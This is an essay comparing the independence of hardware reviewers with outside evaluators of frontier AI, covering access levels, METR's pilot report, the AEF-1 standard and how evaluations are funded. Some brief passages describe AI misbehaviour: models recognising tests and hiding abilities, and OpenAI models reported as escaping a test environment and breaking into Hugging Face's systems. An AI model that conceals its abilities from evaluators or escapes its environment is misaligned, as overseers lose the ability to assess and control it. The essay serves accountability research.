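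An outlet can also combine the two methods by testing a vendor's sample for launch day and checking the result later on a retail unit. This keeps its launch-day readers and makes it riskier for the vendor to send an altered sample, but the outlet still depends on the vendor for the next one. Even an outlet that buys everything may want to ask the vendor's engineers about a strange result, and Gamers Nexus says NVIDIA threatened to withdraw that access.

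### Why some protests worked

NVIDIA reversed its decision on Hardware Unboxed within two days, Intel changed its licence within days of the first report, and MSI released its new software within a week. These were small concessions, since NVIDIA only had to supply a few more cards, Intel to rewrite a licence, and MSI to post some files. Releasing the RTX 5060 driver early to everyone would have been a bigger concession, because unflattering comparisons with the RTX 4060 could have appeared before anyone had bought the new card.

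Written evidence also helped the protesters. Anyone could read Intel's clause, and Hardware Unboxed could quote an email that tied samples to its editorial direction. Withholding a driver is easier to defend because the vendor can say the driver wasn't ready.

Intel also needed Debian's cooperation, because Debian distributes updates to its users and could refuse to distribute this one. Reviewers had no comparable leverage over NVIDIA in 2025. Hollister put NVIDIA's share of the graphics card market at about 90% and gaming at less than a tenth of its revenue. Hollister found the interference puzzling because NVIDIA was risking its reputation for sales it hardly needed. But NVIDIA's position also meant angry gamers could do little damage to the company. This explanation was formed after the fact from a handful of cases, and NVIDIA hasn't said why it gave way in one case and not the other.

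Reviewers might do better if they all refused restrictive conditions, but each has a reason to accept them. If nine out of ten outlets turn down a preview, the tenth gets all the launch-day readers. According to heise online, GameStar was the only outlet in Germany to publish an RTX 5060 preview. c't and heise online had turned down NVIDIA's agreement seven years earlier and were still publishing their tests late.

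## What access do AI evaluators get, and on what terms?

The German magazine c't could refuse NVIDIA's terms because the graphics card it wanted to test would soon be in shops. An AI evaluator who refuses a developer's terms can also wait for the launch, but much of what the evaluator needs will never go on sale.

### Access without permission

A model whose weights anyone can download is the closest equivalent to a retail unit. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training. A tester who has them can run the model on any suitable computer, look at what happens inside it and train it further, even to remove its safeguards. The developer can't change the tester's copy or take it back, so a tester who doubts a result three years later can repeat the test on exactly the same model.

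Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, but anyone can pay to send requests to the companies' servers through a public interface. For a tester, this is more like renting a graphics card than buying one, because the company can change the model, limit the number of requests or close the account. The safeguards also stay on, so a refusal may hide an ability that a determined attacker could still reach. And because the model has already been released, the public already has access to anything dangerous the test finds.

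AI developers decide who gets a model before release, much as hardware vendors decide who gets a review sample. They also decide who may use a version without safeguards, read the full reasoning a model writes while it works, or see internal documents. Hardware reviewers seldom needed this kind of additional access, because they could measure a card's speed, heat and power use without reading the vendor's files.

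### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, says outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access. It doesn't spell out what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

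| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Answers and full reasoning, versions saved during training, versions without safety training, filters the tester can turn off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
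| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the tester's own data, the probability of each possible next word | How the developer ran its internal tests, detailed settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal activity, training methods of the tester's own design | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The word probabilities in AL2 can save a tester a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who can see the probabilities can read off the 0.1% after asking once. If the tester sees only the answers, there is still a 37% chance that the dangerous one hasn't appeared after 1,000 tries.

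Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that models' ability to recognise tests could undermine the risk assessments that the AI Act and California's SB 53 call for. AL3 may help when a model is hiding an ability, because a tester who can see the model's internal activity has some evidence besides its answers. But when Charnock and colleagues published their access levels in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

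They match the levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. In practice, evaluators have had less time than even the lowest level calls for. The Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. That is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it leaves little time to design a new test, discover that it's broken, fix it and run it again.

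### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. All four companies gave METR unusually deep access. Each let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and each supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. Because METR was assessing companies rather than a product about to launch, it didn't have to finish before a release date.

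METR first prepared a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

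However, a company could leave at any point before it approved the release of any non-public facts, and METR wouldn't announce that the company had left. A company could apparently read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten developers join a similar exercise and three of them have a serious problem. Two of those three read their private reports and leave. The public report then covers eight developers, one of which has the problem, so the rate looks like 12.5% instead of 30%. This can mislead the public even if every sentence in the report is true. Readers could allow for the missing results if they knew that two developers had left, but they can't if the developers leave silently. LMArena's leaderboard had the same flaw when developers could keep their worse scores private.

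METR's report covers only four companies, so nobody is likely to calculate a percentage from it. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. A large developer could be missing because METR didn't invite it, or because it declined or left.

A company's option to leave can also affect what evaluators write about the companies that stay. An evaluator who insists on publishing an embarrassing fact may lose the company's whole contribution. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting. It marked a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it left the removal of some interesting supporting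 details unmarked.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Readers know about most of these compromises only because METR listed them.

Letting companies withdraw silently is easier to defend in a first attempt than in a regular exercise. Without that option, some of the four companies might have stayed away, and the public would have learned less. But METR tentatively plans to repeat the process in late 2026, and by then companies will know what to expect. An evaluator could publish the list of participants on the first day, so that companies could still leave but readers would notice.

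### Working inside the company

An evaluator can also work at the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR says an Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration. In July and August, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

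The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. The value of these promises depends on the terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company explain why if it refuses a request. They also recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it disliked it.

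For now, a company that breaks such a promise mostly risks bad publicity. Its written safety policy may not commit it to much either. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for ones that are "available and feasible". An Illinois law, SB 315, is stricter about one kind of outside check. It requires large developers to hire a third party of their choice every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

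### AEF-1, a minimum standard

Evaluators have also tried to agree on terms among themselves. The nonprofit lab Transluce hosted the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, the network planned to release a new standard at the event. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and its first version dates from December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets the main requirements.

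AEF-1's first requirement is enough access and resources. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the freedom to ask the model anything, ideally with access to its internals, plus enough computing power and time to explore. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. It can't make them agree, but it promises to disclose which versions it had and to say publicly if its access wasn't good enough.

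The next requirement is to minimise conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applied, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work.

Evaluators also need analytic autonomy, the freedom to choose their methods and interpret the results. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication to point out confidential business information, but it keeps control of the analysis and wording.

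The standard also covers transparency about methods and results. SecureBio says which tests it ran, which tools and settings it used, and how long it had access. If it had too little time, it explains how that probably affected its judgement. Hardware reviewers similarly list drivers and room temperatures, but when an AI evaluator's list is short, the developer may be at fault.

The last requirement SecureBio describes concerns sensitive information. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and details that could help someone cause harm. Developers can't remove a result just because it makes them look bad, and SecureBio says whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. These terms are stricter than those of METR's pilot, in which companies could remove any non-public information about themselves.

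Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so that the developer can't quote one reassuring sentence and leave out the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, because a score for each task would show them which tasks to train for. It also keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. The developer of a closed model could still log the private tasks, so SecureBio relies partly on a contract that bans training on them.

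This is SecureBio's account of itself. Readers can check whether a published report lists the settings, but they can't check how hard a developer argued over the wording.

AEF-1 is less useful to an organisation that can't get access. Adan and colleagues complain that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the infrastructure to meet them. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computers and model access, had partial independence at best.

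Adan and colleagues' best example is a 2025 exercise by an international network of government institutes. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. But the tests ran on the lead institute's platform, and no public record shows that Kenya's institute ran a model itself. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so the institute may have done more than they could see, or may have chosen to specialise. Still, a partner needs to be able to run the model to check a surprising result for itself.

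### Secrecy and the risk of losing an account

One condition of early access is that evaluators keep quiet. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its answers. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Even telling someone that METR doesn't have a certain model is a slip, because it helps the listener guess which models it does have.

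The rules also limit what staff can say about developers. A METR researcher may say that one company's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task, but should avoid saying, except in official communication, that no company has anything close to a certain ability. Staff must base any comment about a company on public information alone. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent some of the outsiders who know most about unreleased models from speaking freely about them. A hardware embargo usually ends when the product launches, whereas a developer may never release the model that an evaluator saw.

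An independent researcher who uses the public interface signs no separate agreement with the developer but must still accept its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Companies' terms prohibited people from bypassing a model's safeguards, even to assess a threat to national security. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws.

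Intel's 2018 licence banned people from publishing benchmarks, but their processors kept working. An AI developer, by contrast, can enforce its rules by closing a researcher's account, which ends the test immediately. The researcher may also lose access for unrelated work.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test a system in good faith. Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software already have similar protection through company policies, accepted ways of reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

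It's harder to decide who deserves this protection in AI. Someone who repeatedly asks a model how to make a nerve agent may be testing its safeguards or trying to make one, and the requests could look identical. Researchers could register in advance, but it would be better to register with an independent body, because a developer could turn away its critics. A safe harbour would also only make the public interface safer for researchers to use, without giving them deeper access.

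### Agreements with governments

Government institutes have more bargaining power than a lone researcher, but many of them also rely on developers' consent. In August 2024 the US institute, later called CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary, and that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

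Besides early access, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the two institutes examine several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and have told them about known weaknesses and the rules behind the filters. Testers with this information can go straight to the most likely weak points instead of guessing.

CAISI needs no agreement to test Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, because anyone can download the weights. It can publish harsh findings about DeepSeek without losing access, but harsh findings about an American partner could make the next agreement harder to get. Nobody has shown that this risk affects CAISI's reports. A law that guaranteed access would remove the worry, and would also protect CAISI if a company changed its mind about cooperating.

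### The security case for limiting access

Developers have some good reasons not to share everything. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, list seven security risks in giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The list draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and AI company staff, and describes possible problems more than it counts actual incidents.

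The word probabilities that make testing cheaper can also reveal part of a model's design. A model scores every word it could say next, perhaps 100,000 of them, but it calculates all the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If that list had only two numbers, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, and an outsider who had collected two different sets could build any later set from them. By collecting many sets and finding how few are needed to build the rest, the outsider can work out how long the list is, a design detail the developer may want to keep secret.

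A version without safeguards is more worrying because anyone who stole the evaluator's password could use it to plan an attack, but the evaluator needs it to find out what the model can really do. An evaluator who works with several developers could also accidentally pass one company's ideas to another.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them, and that developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Repeating a developer's test exactly may be infeasible if it depends on company secrets or on systems the company can't share securely. The Forum's members are the companies under test, so they benefit from a policy that leaves these choices to them.

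Most of these dangers justify controlling how evaluators work rather than excluding them. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access the job requires and ending it on a fixed date. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers while outsiders run tests, or have evaluators work in its offices on company computers. Security is a particularly weak excuse for limiting a test to one week, because a temporary account can expire after four weeks as easily as after one.

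### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

A developer may keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Starting earlier, say four weeks before launch, gives an evaluator time to do better work, but the version they test may differ more from the final one.

Hardware reviewers caught MSI and ASUS sending them cards with faster settings than customers got, and they could check any sample against one from a shop. An AI evaluator can similarly repeat part of its test on the public model on launch day. Harmless questions that both versions will answer work better for this than questions about weapons, which the public model's safeguards may refuse. Suppose the evaluator asks 1,000 harmless questions and the two versions get different results on 100. By chance alone, their scores would typically differ by about √100, or 10 questions, which is one percentage point. A gap of more than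 two points would suggest that the model had changed. A smaller gap wouldn't rule out a change, since a developer could alter the model's knowledge of biology without changing its arithmetic.

For closed models, a cryptographic hash would be more precise. The developer would hash the weights during the evaluation and again at release, and evaluators could check that the two hashes matched. An outsider would have to trust the developer to hash the right file, unless an evaluator inside the company could watch.

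Even with the same weights, a model can behave differently if its standing instructions, tools or filters change. A developer can change any of these the day after launch, so SecureBio reports the configuration it tested.

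## Who paid for hardware reviews, and why did respected outlets close?

Reviewers need money for testing as well as access to products. Consumer Reports, which buys everything it reviews, spends about $33 million a year on testing, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. Most hardware sites are far smaller and long published their results for free, so they needed money from sources other than readers, often the vendors they were reviewing.

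### What each source of income rewards

The companies most eager to advertise on a graphics card site are the ones that sell graphics cards. If one of them buys a fifth of the site's advertising, a harsh review of its products puts that income at risk. Outlets usually respond by separating reviewing from ad sales. The editor of KitGuru says its reviewers are completely separated from advertising. *How We Make Money* explains that RTINGS also has outside agencies handle its ads. This separation stops a salesperson from editing a review, but it does less at a small site where the owner is also the editor and knows which companies buy the ads.

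RTINGS used to refuse ads, and an older version of its membership page, *Get insider access*, told readers this was to stay unbiased. Later, in *You Might Start Seeing Ads On RTINGS.com*, it announced that it would try them because it was testing more products and didn't want to rely too heavily on any one source of income. This is reasonable, since an outlet with several sources of income can better afford to lose one, but it also means that an outlet will keep a promise to run no ads only while it can afford to.

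Some outlets sell articles as well as ad space. Tom's Hardware distinguishes articles that belong to the client from ones it labels "Presented by" or "Sponsored by". Its own writers produce the second kind, and the sponsor can't review them before publication, but the editors may agree on the topic and headline with the sponsor. A cooling company could therefore help choose the topic of an honest article it pays for, such as whether your computer runs too hot.

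Readers sometimes police sponsored content. When TechPowerUp ran sponsored news posts, readers complained in the comments, so the site closed the comments, and the complaints moved to its forums. TechPowerUp then asked readers to report any sponsor that didn't deliver what they had bought, so the site could publicly shame that sponsor.

Affiliate links create a different pressure, because the outlet earns a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. At 4%, a $300 card earns the outlet $12 and a $600 card earns it $24, while advising the reader to keep the old card earns nothing. RTINGS acknowledges in *Revamping Our Membership Program* (2026) that commissions naturally favour more expensive products unless an outlet guards against it. As evidence of its own restraint, it cites its recommendation of a do-it-yourself air purifier.

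Outlets also license their verdicts. RTINGS sells the right to use its quotes and recommendation badges through a separate company. TweakTown has a similar arrangement, which it says begins only after a review is published and can't influence the score. That timing prevents a vendor from negotiating over a particular review, but vendors only want to license favorable verdicts, so an outlet that gives more awards has more to license.

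Some outlets also work directly for vendors. ServeTheHome's *Editorial and Copyright Policies* lists the companies the site has worked for, including NVIDIA, Samsung, Supermicro, Western Digital and UL, whose subsidiary makes the 3DMark benchmark. It says this work doesn't influence the site's articles. This is more disclosure than readers usually get, but the list doesn't show how much each company paid.

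Video channels also earn money from merchandise and from sponsorship, in which the presenter usually reads out an advertisement. Linus Tech Tips has taken merchandise further than most. The Transcript Desk's *An Unfiltered Conversation with Linus Tech Tips* covers why the channel's shop is a product company rather than an ordinary merchandise business. Selling its own products makes a channel less dependent on sponsors, but it creates a new conflict of interest if the channel also reviews competing products.

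Almost none of these outlets publish how much each source of revenue brings in. Consumer Reports is the exception. It takes no advertising and gets about 70% of its revenue from more than 4 million paying members. The rest comes from donations, brand licensing and a small amount of affiliate income. Its testing budget is about $8 per member per year.

### Expensive to test, free to copy

In 2013 The Tech Report started writing data to several solid-state drives to find out how much they could take before they failed. The last drive died more than 18 months later. The main result was that the drives lasted far longer than their makers had promised. Anyone who read that one sentence elsewhere had most of what a buyer needed, and The Tech Report got nothing for it. Samsung, whose drives had done well, got an advertisement out of The Tech Report's work by making a comic music video about the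 experiment.

Copyright covers a review's wording and pictures, but generally not a fact such as a frame rate. ServeTheHome lets other news sites reproduce up to 300 consecutive characters of an article in a synopsis that links back to it. That is enough room for the main finding of most reviews.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. If people can benefit from something without paying for it, whoever produces it may not earn enough to keep going. The reviewer described earlier needed 270 hours to test 30 graphics cards in 20 games. At $40 an hour, the labour alone costs $10,800. If advertising brings in $10 per thousand page views, the outlet needs 1.08 million views to cover that cost. If half of the interested readers get the result from a summary on another site, the outlet needs 2.16 million interested readers to get those views. The other site has spent perhaps an hour on its summary.

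Review results also lose value quickly. According to another version of *Get insider access*, RTINGS once sold subscribers its measurements and scores, without the review text, usually three to five days before everyone else got them. The offer only made sense if a few days mattered to some readers. An outlet that spends an extra week after a graphics card's launch checking its numbers may publish the best review after most of its readers have already bought the card.

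How long a review stays useful varies by product. A good television review can help buyers for as long as the model is on sale, and RTINGS keeps its units until the maker discontinues them so that it can retest them. Retesting keeps each review useful for longer, but it requires RTINGS to store a great many televisions.

AI has made copying easier. RTINGS complains that AI systems collect and reuse its results, often without attribution or the context needed to interpret them, and that fewer people click through from Google than before. Visits to Consumer Reports have fallen by double digits over 18 months, at times by nearly 30%. Its marketing chief told What's New in Publishing that the organisation wants AI answers to reflect its findings even if the reader never visits. Consumer Reports can take that view because it has 4 million members, but a site that depends on page views loses income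 when readers get its findings elsewhere.

### AnandTech, HardOCP and The Tech Report

AnandTech published its last article on 30 August 2024, after 27 years and about 21,500 articles. Its editor, Smith (2024), explained in *End of the Road* that "the market for written tech journalism is not what it once was" and never would be again. Smith added that social media and changes in advertising had made shallow, sensational reporting more lucrative.

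Smith didn't blame vendors, and thanked AnandTech's two successive publishers, Purch and Future, for giving the site complete editorial freedom until its final day. Smith wrote that a more cynical publisher could undoubtedly have made more money from the site. The farewell gave no financial figures, and it appeared on the publisher's own website, where Smith was unlikely to criticize the publisher. But if the account is right, AnandTech closed even though it had kept its independence.

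Future kept Tom's Hardware, which it also owned, and a couple of AnandTech's people had already moved there. Future promised to leave AnandTech's articles online indefinitely. According to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, the site went offline on 1 August 2025 and its address began sending visitors to the forums. Sims points out in *AnandTech's 27-year archive has vanished, but someone uploaded a 74 GB backup* that the promise had lasted a little over 11 months. Volunteers had saved copies, but the investigation that exposed Samsung's benchmark boosting was no longer available from its publisher.

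HardOCP, the site that caught ATI's driver in 2001, stopped publishing for a different reason. Its founder, Kyle Bennett, took a job at Intel in March 2019. PC Gamer's *HardOCP is getting 'mothballed' as Kyle Bennett leaves to join Intel* reports that Bennett chose to "mothball" the site rather than sell it, and didn't want to see it "turned into something that I would not be proud of". In The Technovore's *HardOCP ceases publication* (2019), Bennett also acknowledges that working for Intel while owning a big enthusiast forum raised conflicts of interest. Bennett planned to sell the forum to a trusted company and remove all its advertising and commission links. Volunteers would run it with regular donations made through Patreon, according to TechPowerUp's *Kyle Bennett of HardOCP Joins Intel as Director of Enthusiast Engagement* (2019).

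The Tech Report shows why a founder might worry about selling. Scott Wasson, who had popularised frame-time testing there, left for AMD in December 2015 and sold the site to its business manager in March 2018. Its next editor stepped down that December, and the site soon passed to outside investors. They relaunched it with a new design in July 2019, and within weeks it had shifted from hardware reviews to general technology articles.

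The Tech Report's new owners still had its old articles and the reputation that came with them. The site replaced the former editor's name with a later editor's on articles going back to 2014. It also republished Wasson's 2011 article on frame times with a date in December 2024, nine years after he left. A reader could easily have thought the site was still doing that kind of work. Bennett avoided this by keeping HardOCP's name and articles, but that meant ending the reviews.

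### Why did leading reviewers join vendors?

Bennett was at least the fourth well-known reviewer in five years to join a vendor. Fudzilla's *HardOCP's Kyle Bennett joins Intel* (2019) suggests that Anand Lal Shimpi, AnandTech's founder, started the trend.

| Reviewer | Outlet | Left | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand Lal Shimpi | AnandTech | August 2014 | Apple |
| Scott Wasson | The Tech Report | December 2015 | AMD, graphics division |
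| Ryan Shrout | PC Perspective | October 2018 | Intel, as chief performance strategist |
| Kyle Bennett | HardOCP | March 2019 | Intel, as Director of Enthusiast Engagement |

One explanation is capture, where a company gains influence over the people who are supposed to judge it. A reviewer who hopes to work for Intel one day may go easy on Intel now. The other is that these reviewers had rare skills, and vendors could pay more for them than a website could.

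Wasson's case fits the second explanation well. The Tech Report's *Taking the reins*, by the editor who took over, explains that AMD's graphics group wanted Wasson to improve its products with the same frame-time methods that had embarrassed the company. Other reviewers may have concluded that finding a vendor's faults could help them get hired.

Bennett's job, in a marketing group, was less technical. He was meant to "reconnect" Intel with overclockers, gamers and other enthusiasts. Intel was presumably paying at least partly for the standing he had earned with them over two decades of reviewing. A vendor can therefore buy the credibility a reviewer has already built, though that doesn't make HardOCP's old reviews any less honest.

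Shimpi publicly gave a simpler explanation for leaving. In his farewell, quoted in *Anand Lal Shimpi retires from AnandTech* (2014), he noted that at 32 he had spent over half his life on the site and said it was "time for a change". Knight's *AnandTech ends its 27-year run in online tech publishing* reports his move to Apple.

None of these accounts includes salaries, so better pay is also a guess, though a plausible one. Smith writes that former AnandTech editors went into hardware and software development, consulting, business analysis and launching rockets. A rocket company gains nothing from softer graphics card reviews, so at least some employers wanted the editors for their ability.

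Wasson didn't sell The Tech Report until more than two years after he joined AMD, so during that time an AMD employee owned a site that reviewed AMD's products. That was a conflict of interest, even if the job offer didn't create one. The site's new editor promised "staunchly independent reporting", and there's no evidence that AMD got more favorable reviews. Bennett's arrangement avoided such a conflict because HardOCP published no more reviews.

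To look for capture, somebody could compare each reviewer's last year of verdicts on the future employer's products with other outlets' verdicts on the same products. It would be suspicious if the reviewer was consistently more generous, but a comparison of only four people couldn't prove much either way.

Whatever the motive, the outlets lost people who were hard to replace. An outlet can survive losing its founder, as AnandTech did for ten years after Shimpi left. But after a small publisher pays to train an excellent tester, a vendor worth billions can make that tester a better offer.

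### What the survivors sell

The outlets that lasted have increasingly asked readers to pay. In August 2025, a year after AnandTech closed, Future began testing a paid membership at Tom's Hardware, one of a handful of its titles with a digital subscription (Tobitt, 2025, *Future expands paid online content offering with Tom's Hardware launch*). The test came too late to show whether AnandTech's readers would have paid for its long technical articles. *Why parts of Tom's Hardware now have a paywall* says the site's existing kinds of article will stay free. RTINGS went further in March 2026 and put its full test results behind a paywall.

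| Outlet | Price | What paying readers get |
|---|---|---|
| RTINGS | $10 a month or $45 a year | Full test results and detailed analysis |
| Tom's Hardware | $7 a month or $29 a year | Extra features and analysis, a newsletter, and Bench, a database of test results |
| TechPowerUp | from $4 a month (2020) | No ads, and a private part of the forum |

The prices for RTINGS come from Neowin's forum, those for Tom's Hardware from *Subscribe to Tom’s Hardware Premium*, and those for TechPowerUp from its announcement launching its Patreon page (TechPowerUp, 2020).

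RTINGS and Tom's Hardware each sell a collection of results. A rival can repeat one laptop's battery life in a sentence, but a reader choosing between forty laptops wants all forty measured the same way. To compete, another outlet would have to buy and test the forty laptops or copy the whole database. Copying a database used to take a lot of work and be easy to notice. Software can now do it automatically, and RTINGS says it has a paywall partly to limit such copying.

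Gamers Nexus relies more on its people. Viewers can find frame rates elsewhere, but only Gamers Nexus has Steve Burke to explain the odd ones. The channel also publishes documentary investigations, which are much harder to replace with a summary than a chart is. One is a three-hour documentary on the smuggling of graphics chips into China, which Burke discusses in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs get smuggled to China*.

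Besides advising members, Consumer Reports reports dangerous products to their manufacturers and, if a manufacturer won't act, to legislators. Members who value this work may keep paying even in a year when they don't need a new washing machine. But a new outlet can't simply adopt this model, because Consumer Reports is 90 years old and built its membership long before the web. Most of its paying members are 55 or older, and it is spending $3 million on a campaign to attract people between 35 and 55.

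A smaller outlet would find it hard to sell enough memberships to fund its testing. If a tester costs $90,000 a year in pay and overheads, RTINGS needs 2,000 full-price annual memberships to cover one tester, not counting the televisions it buys. Tom's Hardware would need about 3,100. RTINGS hasn't published membership figures that would show whether its paywall is working. One disappointed reader on the Neowin forum thought the paywall would put RTINGS out of business, but that is only one person's opinion.

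A paywall makes an outlet less dependent on advertisers, but it also makes the outlet's work harder to check. When RTINGS's results were free, anyone could check its conclusions. Now an outsider who suspects a mistake needs a membership to see the full data.

### Does reader funding make a reviewer independent?

RTINGS argues that membership gives it the right incentives, because people won't subscribe unless the information is useful, accurate and worth paying for. This is partly true, since a vendor can't cancel readers' subscriptions. But while most readers can tell whether a review is entertaining, timely and favorable to the card they already own, they can't tell directly whether its measurements are accurate, which is why they need a reviewer.

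An outlet funded by advertising and sponsorship depends on its readers' attention rather than their money, so it needs views even if none of its advertisers makes anything it reviews. ServeTheHome's *Farewell to AnandTech After Over 27 Years* (2024) describes the strain of aiming for one article a day, because each article must then attract a very large audience. Many competitors instead publish much more. Linus Tech Tips took on so much work that its staff missed obvious errors.

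Revenue from yearly subscriptions depends less on any one article, so it should reduce the pressure to publish quickly. Early access can bring that pressure back, since subscribers who pay to see results a few days sooner will notice when the results are late.

Audiences also influence what gets reviewed. TechPowerUp's founder used to tell would-be donors to give to charity instead. After the site opened a Patreon page, gold-level supporters could vote on what it reviewed next, as the founder confirmed on its forum. RTINGS lets its community vote as well. Voting keeps vendors from choosing the products, but it tends to favor products people have already heard of, so a good monitor from an unknown company may never get enough votes to be reviewed.

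Loyalty is harder to document. If 60% of an outlet's members own AMD graphics cards and it reports that the new AMD card is a poor buy, some of them will feel insulted, and a few may cancel their memberships. Gamers Nexus plainly expects this reaction. Its *Errors, Corrections, & Data* says that neither manufacturers nor the audience control the outlet's opinions, and that an unpopular opinion isn't an error. Gamers Nexus says it checks when viewers allege a mistake, but that many of them are wrong. One viewer complained that two charts for the same game disagreed, but one chart had ray tracing on and the other had it off.

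The page shows that Gamers Nexus has thought about the problem, but doesn't show that it has escaped it. It also describes a trade-off between protecting independence and having enough people to check for errors. The channel refuses to grow beyond a certain size because it believes a bigger team would become too focused on money, and it says that as a result its staff sometimes lack the stamina to catch every small mistake.

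The strongest temptation for reviewers may be to provoke outrage. A video accusing a vendor of cheating will usually attract more views than one reporting that a power supply works as advertised. This incentive has done some good, because many of the accusations in the hardware press were well supported. But an accusation attracts views before anyone has checked whether it is true, and a correction rarely gets as many.

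The evidence for these claims is thin. Smith's remark about sensationalism is an experienced editor's judgement, ServeTheHome's is one publisher's account of its own worries, and the outlets' policies are promises. No outlet has published how many members cancelled after an unpopular verdict. A better test would compare how reader-funded and vendor-funded outlets scored the same products over several years, and check both sets of scores against later evidence such as failure rates.

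Until somebody does that, the best argument for reader funding is that it spreads the risk. If one advertiser provides half of an outlet's income, that advertiser can threaten the business by pulling its ads. Consumer Reports would lose very little if any one of its 4 million members left, though losing a tenth of them over the same review would hurt it.

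## Who pays for AI evaluation, and which arrangements could last?

No AI evaluator has anything like Consumer Reports' 4 million paying members, and developers themselves run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covers 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and traces each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

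A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of the outside evaluation work. The paper finds that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, but that is a weak test because funders don't award grants at random. It would be more useful to know how many evaluators would have to close if their biggest funder withdrew.

The 68% also covers only the evaluations developers chose to report, so it may not show who does most of the testing. Developers decide what goes into a system card, and Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that this lets them boost the findings they like. An outside test that no card cites isn't counted. A quick run of a public benchmark and a month of work by outside specialists each count as one evaluation.

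### Donations and free tokens

The best-known evaluators get their money in quite different ways.

| Evaluator | Main income | What it gets from developers | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free tokens, but no money | Names its donors without amounts |
| Epoch AI | Donations, plus some contracts | Fees for building benchmarks and testing models | $22.7 million from one donor in October 2026 |
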